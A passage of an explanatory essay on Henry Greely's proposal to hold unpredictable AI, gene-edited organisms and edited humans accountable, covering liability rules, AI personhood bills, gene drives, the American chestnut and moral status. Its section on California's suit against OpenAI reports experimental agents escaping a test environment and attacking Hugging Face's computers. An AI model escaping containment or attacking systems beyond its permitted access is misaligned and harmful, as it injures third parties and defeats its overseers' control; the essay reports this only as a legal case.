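For example, suppose the warehouse AI has a 1% chance each year of starting the $5 million fire, and $20,000 of extra testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. The testing would prevent an average of $25,000 of damage a year, so it is worth doing. But if the only liability is the AI's $1 million, the testing saves the insurer an average of only $5,000. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a lower premium, a developer that cared only about money would skip the testing. Strict liability would make the developer responsible for the full $5 million, so it would pay for the testing.

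A negligence rule could produce the same result if a court recognised that a careful developer would have done the test. This is the best reply available to Greely, because his hospital model lets a court treat the failure to make an AI more predictable as careless in itself. The reply works less well when the court cannot tell what test would have been reasonable. Under negligence, the developer also does not pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so it has little reason to ask whether it should run such a risky system at all.

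Greely blames random behaviour on whoever caused it, which suggests another repair. Applying the same principle to AI would make developers accountable for choosing to build an unpredictable system, and would remove the perverse incentive. It would also remove most of the difference between the AI and the microwave, because developers of unpredictable AI nearly always know it is unpredictable.

### Current law and proposals

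The law has mostly moved away from Greely's proposal. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that robots are unlike corporations because human beings represent and direct a corporation. The first argument is much weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, but the second still holds, since an AI would need a person or a company to hire its lawyer and arrange its insurance. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI did not need legal personality.

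The European Union instead extended the liability of manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect, and a court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer which designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, which is close to the reverse of Greely's hypothesis. A manufacturer can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove that defence. The directive also compensates only individuals, so in the warehouse example it would help the families next door but not the shop.

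Several American states have tried to rule out AI personhood. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or bodies of water. Fox News reported on a 2022 Idaho measure that reserves personhood for human beings and a Missouri bill that would declare AI non-sentient. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky state representative had proposed a law to prevent anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

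Ohio's House Bill 469 would rule out almost all of Greely's scheme. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that under the bill an AI could neither bear liability nor own property, so it could not hold a fund of its own. Users or owners would be responsible for any harm their AI caused, whether they used it as intended or misused it, and developers and manufacturers would be responsible for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. A parent company could not always shield itself behind an AI subsidiary either, because a victim could hold it liable by showing, for instance, that it had deliberately left the subsidiary without enough money to pay for damage.

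The bill has made little progress. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, a committee held three hearings on it in October and November 2025, and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it at the last one. The committee had held no more hearings by June 2026. In *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for any AI legislation. If the bill did not pass before the two-year session ended, it would have to start again.

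Proposals in Congress have concentrated on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If a developer neither foresaw nor controlled an action, Greely would see that as a reason to look first to the AI, whereas the draft would make the developer pay. In the warehouse example, the neighbours would turn first to the company that used the AI under the Ohio bill, and would turn to the company that made it under the federal draft. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

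### Foreseeable harm from unpredictable AI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows why it matters exactly what someone is supposed to predict. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", but also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

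The two statements are compatible. Perhaps nobody could have said which company the agents would attack, or when and how. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack, removed safeguards for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws and supervised it poorly. Anyone who knew all that could have foreseen some kind of attack. Similarly, a tiger's keeper cannot predict whom it will maul, but knows that it may maul someone if it gets out.

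Greely defines his hypothesis in terms of an entity's behaviour and does not distinguish particular acts from kinds of harm. If he means particular acts, the agents were unpredictable and accountability shifts towards them, but if he means kinds of harm, it stays with OpenAI. The second reading fits negligence law better, since courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would occur. The Canadian mink farmers were liable even though they had no reason to expect their own dog to jump that particular fence. On this reading, though, an AI's well-known tendency to behave unpredictably would do little to excuse its developer.

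The case may not settle any of this. California is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, which is interference with rights the community shares, so the court need not decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender profits and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

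The defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its business, along with 100 placeholders for parties not yet identified. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta dismissing the idea of blaming the agents: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Greely could accept much of that, because his scheme would still let a court find the developer negligent, and testing AI that can hack might well count as one of his dangerous uses. Suing the agents too would have made a practical difference only if someone had insured them.

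## Gene-edited organisms, legal protection and moral status

Greely considers gene-edited organisms hard to control because, unlike washing machines, they reproduce without human help, and hard to predict because they mutate and meet new environments. A company can usually shut down AI agents that misbehave, but an organism breeding in the wild can't be stopped that way unless someone built in a means of doing so.

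Greely's evidence comes mostly from species that people moved rather than edited. Eugene Schieffelin released 100 starlings in New York's Central Park in 1890 and 1891, and Greely says they now have more than 200 million descendants in North America. Coyotes spread across most of the continent, and into its suburbs, after people killed off the wolves. Greely also cites Australia's cane toads, Guam's tree snakes and several other invaders, and says nobody predicted their disastrous effects.

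This list includes only introductions that went badly, so it can't show how often a new organism gets out of control. It is also better evidence about releasing organisms than about editing them. One of Greely's examples of what CRISPR can do is a virus-resistant pig, which in a barn is about as easy to control as any other pig. Greely partly accepts this point, since he would allow the same rules for people who deliberately release exotic species.

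### How fast a gene drive spreads

A gene drive is a genetic construct that copies itself into offspring and so spreads faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass on one at random, so an edited gene that brings no advantage does not tend to become more common. When an animal inherits one edited and one unedited copy, a CRISPR drive cuts the unedited copy, and the cell repairs the cut using the edited copy as a template. The animal then has two edited copies to pass on.

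In an idealised case where animals mate at random, the copying never fails and the edit does not harm its carriers, an animal stays unedited only if it inherits an unedited copy from both parents. If the unedited share of the gene pool is *u*, the share in the next generation is *u* × *u*. An unedited share of 99% falls to 98.01% after one generation, and after *n* generations it is 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

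| Generation | Edited share with a gene drive | Edited share with ordinary inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 6 | 47% | 1% |
| 7 | 72% | 1% |
| 8 | 92% | 1% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 1% |

The edited gene is still uncommon after three generations, so anyone monitoring the population might be late to notice a mistake. Nine generations could take less than a year in mosquitoes, but more than two centuries in a species that breeds every 25 years.

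Real drives are slower because the copying sometimes fails. If it worked only half the time, the edited share would reach about 30% after nine generations. Some failed repairs also leave a sequence that the drive can no longer cut, and this resistance is passed to the next generation. If the edit makes its carriers less fertile, natural selection favours the resistant animals. Wild populations are also scattered, so a drive may never reach some of them. By the end of 2025, no engineered gene drive was publicly known to have been released into the wild, and the evidence came from caged populations and computer models.

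The idealised gene drive, like a cat hunting birds, is predictable but hard to control, so Greely's hypothesis again gives no clear answer. It seems wrong to excuse the creator because nobody can stop the drive, when the creator deliberately built something that would spread by itself.

### Regulating releases and paying for harm

Greely presents most of the essay as a prediction, but he recommends immediately adopting a new regulatory strategy for edited organisms. It would prohibit releasing a genetically modified organism unless an assessment finds that its benefits at least match its risks. Because some assessments will be wrong, he also wants ways to control unexpected effects and compensate for the harm.

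Greely suggests strict liability for some kinds of release. For safer releases, creators might be liable only if they were negligent in designing or releasing the organism. Regulators could also require or encourage limits on the organism's spread, such as a "kill switch" or a gene drive that stops after a few generations.

These remedies make more sense than the hypothesis behind them. On its own, the hypothesis creates the same perverse incentive here as it does for AI developers, because a developer who added a kill switch would become more accountable for any harm that still occurred.

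Greely also imagines holding the new organism itself accountable through assets or insurance, as he proposes for AI. The idea fits organisms even less well. A court can seize and sell a ship, but a flock of starlings has no value to a creditor and cannot obey an injunction. It may also be unclear which animals are the defendant. By the ninth generation of the idealised gene drive, nearly every member of the species would carry the edited gene. The only sanction left would be to exterminate them, which would cost money and raise none.

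In practice, then, holding an organism accountable would mean claiming from a fund that somebody set up before releasing it. To decide the size of such a fund in 1890, an insurer would have had to guess how much damage 100 starlings might eventually do across North America. Someone would also need to be entitled to claim from the fund, and much of the damage invasive species do is to wild plants and animals that nobody owns. A legislature could let a public agency claim on their behalf, but Greely does not discuss this.

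Greely later set out a fuller scheme in *Rewriting (Non-Human) Nature* (2022), which does not cover the organism's own accountability. Anyone modifying a non-human organism would have to register the plan with a designated authority, which could demand health or environmental tests in proportion to the risk. The rules would differ for organisms that stay in a laboratory and those that people release. Researchers would have to "sign" the organism's DNA with their own or their institution's identity and have a plan for cleaning up if things went wrong. That plan could rely on measures such as kill switches or insurance. The signature would help with a problem Greely noted in 2018, that accidental releases of exotic species are often untraceable. The scheme also covers hybrids, clones and other altered organisms, because they can pose similar risks.

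### The American chestnut

In 2018 Greely's example of a low-risk release was an American chestnut engineered to resist the blight that kills the species. He thought the potential harm might be so small that liability for negligence would be enough.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has since cleared such a tree, Darling 54, developed by researchers at the State University of New York's College of Environmental Science and Forestry (SUNY ESF). *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026) dates the announcement to 28 August 2026. The department found the trees unlikely to threaten other plants, according to SUNY ESF's *USDA Approval Advances Efforts to Restore the American Chestnut* (2026). Its rules for certain genetically engineered organisms no longer apply to the tree, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered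 American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026). *Unprecedented Irreversible Risk to Forests* (Taylor, Petermann and Lee, 2026) reports that the tree still needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency in late September.

The finding supports Greely's view that the danger is low, but opponents dispute that the tree is sound. In *USDA Approves Defective GMO Tree for Release into Wild Forests*, Taylor, Petermann and Lee (2026) allege that the tree has a deleted gene, dies at a high rate and has lost blight resistance, and that researchers spent seven years testing the wrong tree. They wrote for the Global Justice Ecology Project, which campaigns against the tree. The USDA approved the tree anyway.

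If the claims are true, the chestnut is a different kind of failure from the starlings. A chestnut that dies young is unlikely to overrun a forest, but it would disappoint the landowner who planted it, and its pollen could carry the defect into wild chestnuts. Negligence law would suit the landowner's claim quite well, because testing the wrong tree for years looks like a failure of reasonable care. It would do little for the wild trees unless someone had the right to sue on their behalf. The case also shows that an organism can pose little danger and still be hard to predict, since a developer can't predict much about one tree by testing another.

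### Edited humans

Greely's closing example is a person whose genes someone else has edited. The edits might be chosen by parents, a government, a health care institution or even an AI. He asks whether the choosers are more accountable for how that person behaves if the edits make the person's characteristics more predictable and controlled. He notes that Michael Sandel had suggested they are, and says that his own framework implies Sandel may be right.

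Sandel, a political philosopher, argued in his 2004 essay *The Case Against Perfection* that as parents gain the power to select their children's traits, they become responsible for choosing, or failing to choose, the right ones. He regarded this responsibility as a burden and made it part of his case against genetic enhancement. Greely treats it as a consequence of his hypothesis and does not say whether it would be bad.

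In Sandel's version, parents who decline to edit are responsible too. Greely's hypothesis may have the same implication. If controllability depends on what parents *could* determine, the technology makes a child more controllable whether or not they use it.

Greely also goes further than Sandel, who was writing about traits, by asking about behaviour, which genes determine much less reliably. Even men with the Brunner syndrome mutation differ in how aggressive they are. Choosing a daughter's height would not make her decisions predictable. The hypothesis also implies that the edited person becomes less accountable as the choosers become more so. A competent adult could then offer her parents' choices as an excuse for a crime, although she was as able as anyone else to decide against it.

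### Being owed protection

Whether an edited person is accountable for a crime is a separate question from whether other people may mistreat her. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it can be held accountable. A baby, for example, has moral status but is not accountable for anything. Scrapping a ship does not wrong it, even though a ship can be a defendant. Greely's malaria-resistant mosquito raises both the question of who should pay if its release goes wrong and the question of whether its own interests matter. Greely notes that the edit is not meant to improve the mosquito's health, but he does not discuss its interests.

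The essay comes closest to discussing moral status when Greely suggests punishing an AI with something it finds unpleasant or painful. This would work only on an AI that could suffer. Such an AI would have an interest in not suffering, so a court would need to ask whether the punishment was cruel as well as whether it was effective.

Greely was already working on moral status. Two months before the essay appeared, he, Farahany and 15 colleagues asked in *Nature* whether laboratory-grown brain tissue that seemed to have conscious experiences would deserve any of the protections given to research subjects. In a blog post that September, Greely (2018) wrote that his work in neuroethics had until then dealt almost entirely with the effects of neuroscience outside research.

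In a 2021 article, Greely described four kinds of "human brain surrogate": gene-edited animals, animals with some human brain cells, brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) and living human brain tissue kept outside the body. Neuroskeptic's *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"* quotes his definition of them as "simulacrums of living human brains that are not inside living human beings". Scientists use surrogates because ethics and law restrict what they can do to a living person's brain. But the more closely a surrogate resembles a human brain, the more useful it is and the stronger its claim to some of the same respect. Greely calls this a dilemma, and it arises whether or not an organoid could be responsible for anything.

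Knoppers and Greely had proposed a legal test for some of these cases in *Science* in December 2019, suggesting that the law should treat a living organism as human if it is "substantially" human. Having a human genome is not enough, because a single white blood cell has one, and people with unusual genomes still count as human. A mouse with a human immune system would fail the test. They extend the idea to body parts, so a pig's kidney modified to work in a person might count as human tissue after years in that person's body. They reject any fixed percentage and leave the decision to judgment, as the law already does with words such as "unreasonable".

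The test protects people with rare mutations, animal transplants or mechanical implants, which matters if gene editing becomes common. But it depends on how human something is, so a chimpanzee or an AI would fail it however much it could suffer. Knoppers and Greely mention the impressive minds of great apes and dolphins but don't say how the law should treat them.

### Legal personhood for insects and AI systems

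Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, makes a much more inclusive proposal in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025). He argues that the law should treat many insects and some future AI systems as persons so that they can have rights for their own sakes, whereas Greely wanted personhood for AI mainly so that it could bear duties. Sebo points out that children already have rights without the duties of adults.

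He argues that drunk driving is wrong even if a particular trip has only a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and that people should likewise give some weight to a being's interests if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it matters morally. He then considers four theories of what makes someone a legal person: belonging to the human species, being covered by a social contract, being a member of a community, or having certain capacities. The last three each have a strict version that would exclude many humans and a looser one that might include other beings.

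Sebo makes deliberately sceptical assumptions. He gives the species theory a one in four chance of being right, and each of the six other versions one in eight. He supposes that insects and AI systems have no chance of being persons under the species theory or the strict versions, and only a one in eight chance under each of the three loose versions. The total is 3 × ⅛ × ⅛, or about 4.7%, which he rounds to one in twenty. The exact figures hardly matter, because the chance under each loose version would have to fall below about one in 375 before the total dropped under one in a thousand.

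Critics object that this would demand too much. By one estimate, a quintillion insects are alive at any time. New York's highest court similarly warned of a slippery slope in 2022, when it refused to recognise an elephant named Happy as a legal person. The law professor Richard Cupp adds that animal personhood would have no clear stopping point. He also thinks that persons should normally have responsibilities as well as rights, which would link the two questions that Sebo separates.

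Sebo replies that rights can be weak and give way to human needs, as when people kill in self-defence. A judge could hear the claims of billions of insects together, in what Sebo calls "the ultimate class action lawsuit". If the law still could not handle all these claims, he says, that would be a tragedy, but it would not show that insects lack rights.

This makes the proposal less demanding, but also makes it unclear what personhood would add. After a 2021 report found a realistic possibility that octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, the United Kingdom extended its animal sentience law to them without making them persons. Sebo accepts that an intermediate status might be an alternative. His calculation supports giving insects some consideration, but a small chance that they matter does not by itself show that they need standing in court.

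### Reception of the essay

No sustained discussion of Greely's essay in animal law or AI ethics has been found, although some may exist. *Henry T. Greely CV 4.25* (2025) lists many publications after 2018 on edited embryos, organoids and chimeras, but no later title mentions the comparison between pets, people and machines.

The most likely sequel to the essay is *The Law of the Tetrapods* (2020), in which Greely asks whether "technology law" should be its own field. He names four issues that recur across technologies: responsibility, privacy, security and property. The abstract does not mention predictability or control. Greely did not cite the 2018 essay in his article with Knoppers or in his 2022 proposal for regulating edited organisms, although the proposal again discusses kill switches and insurance.
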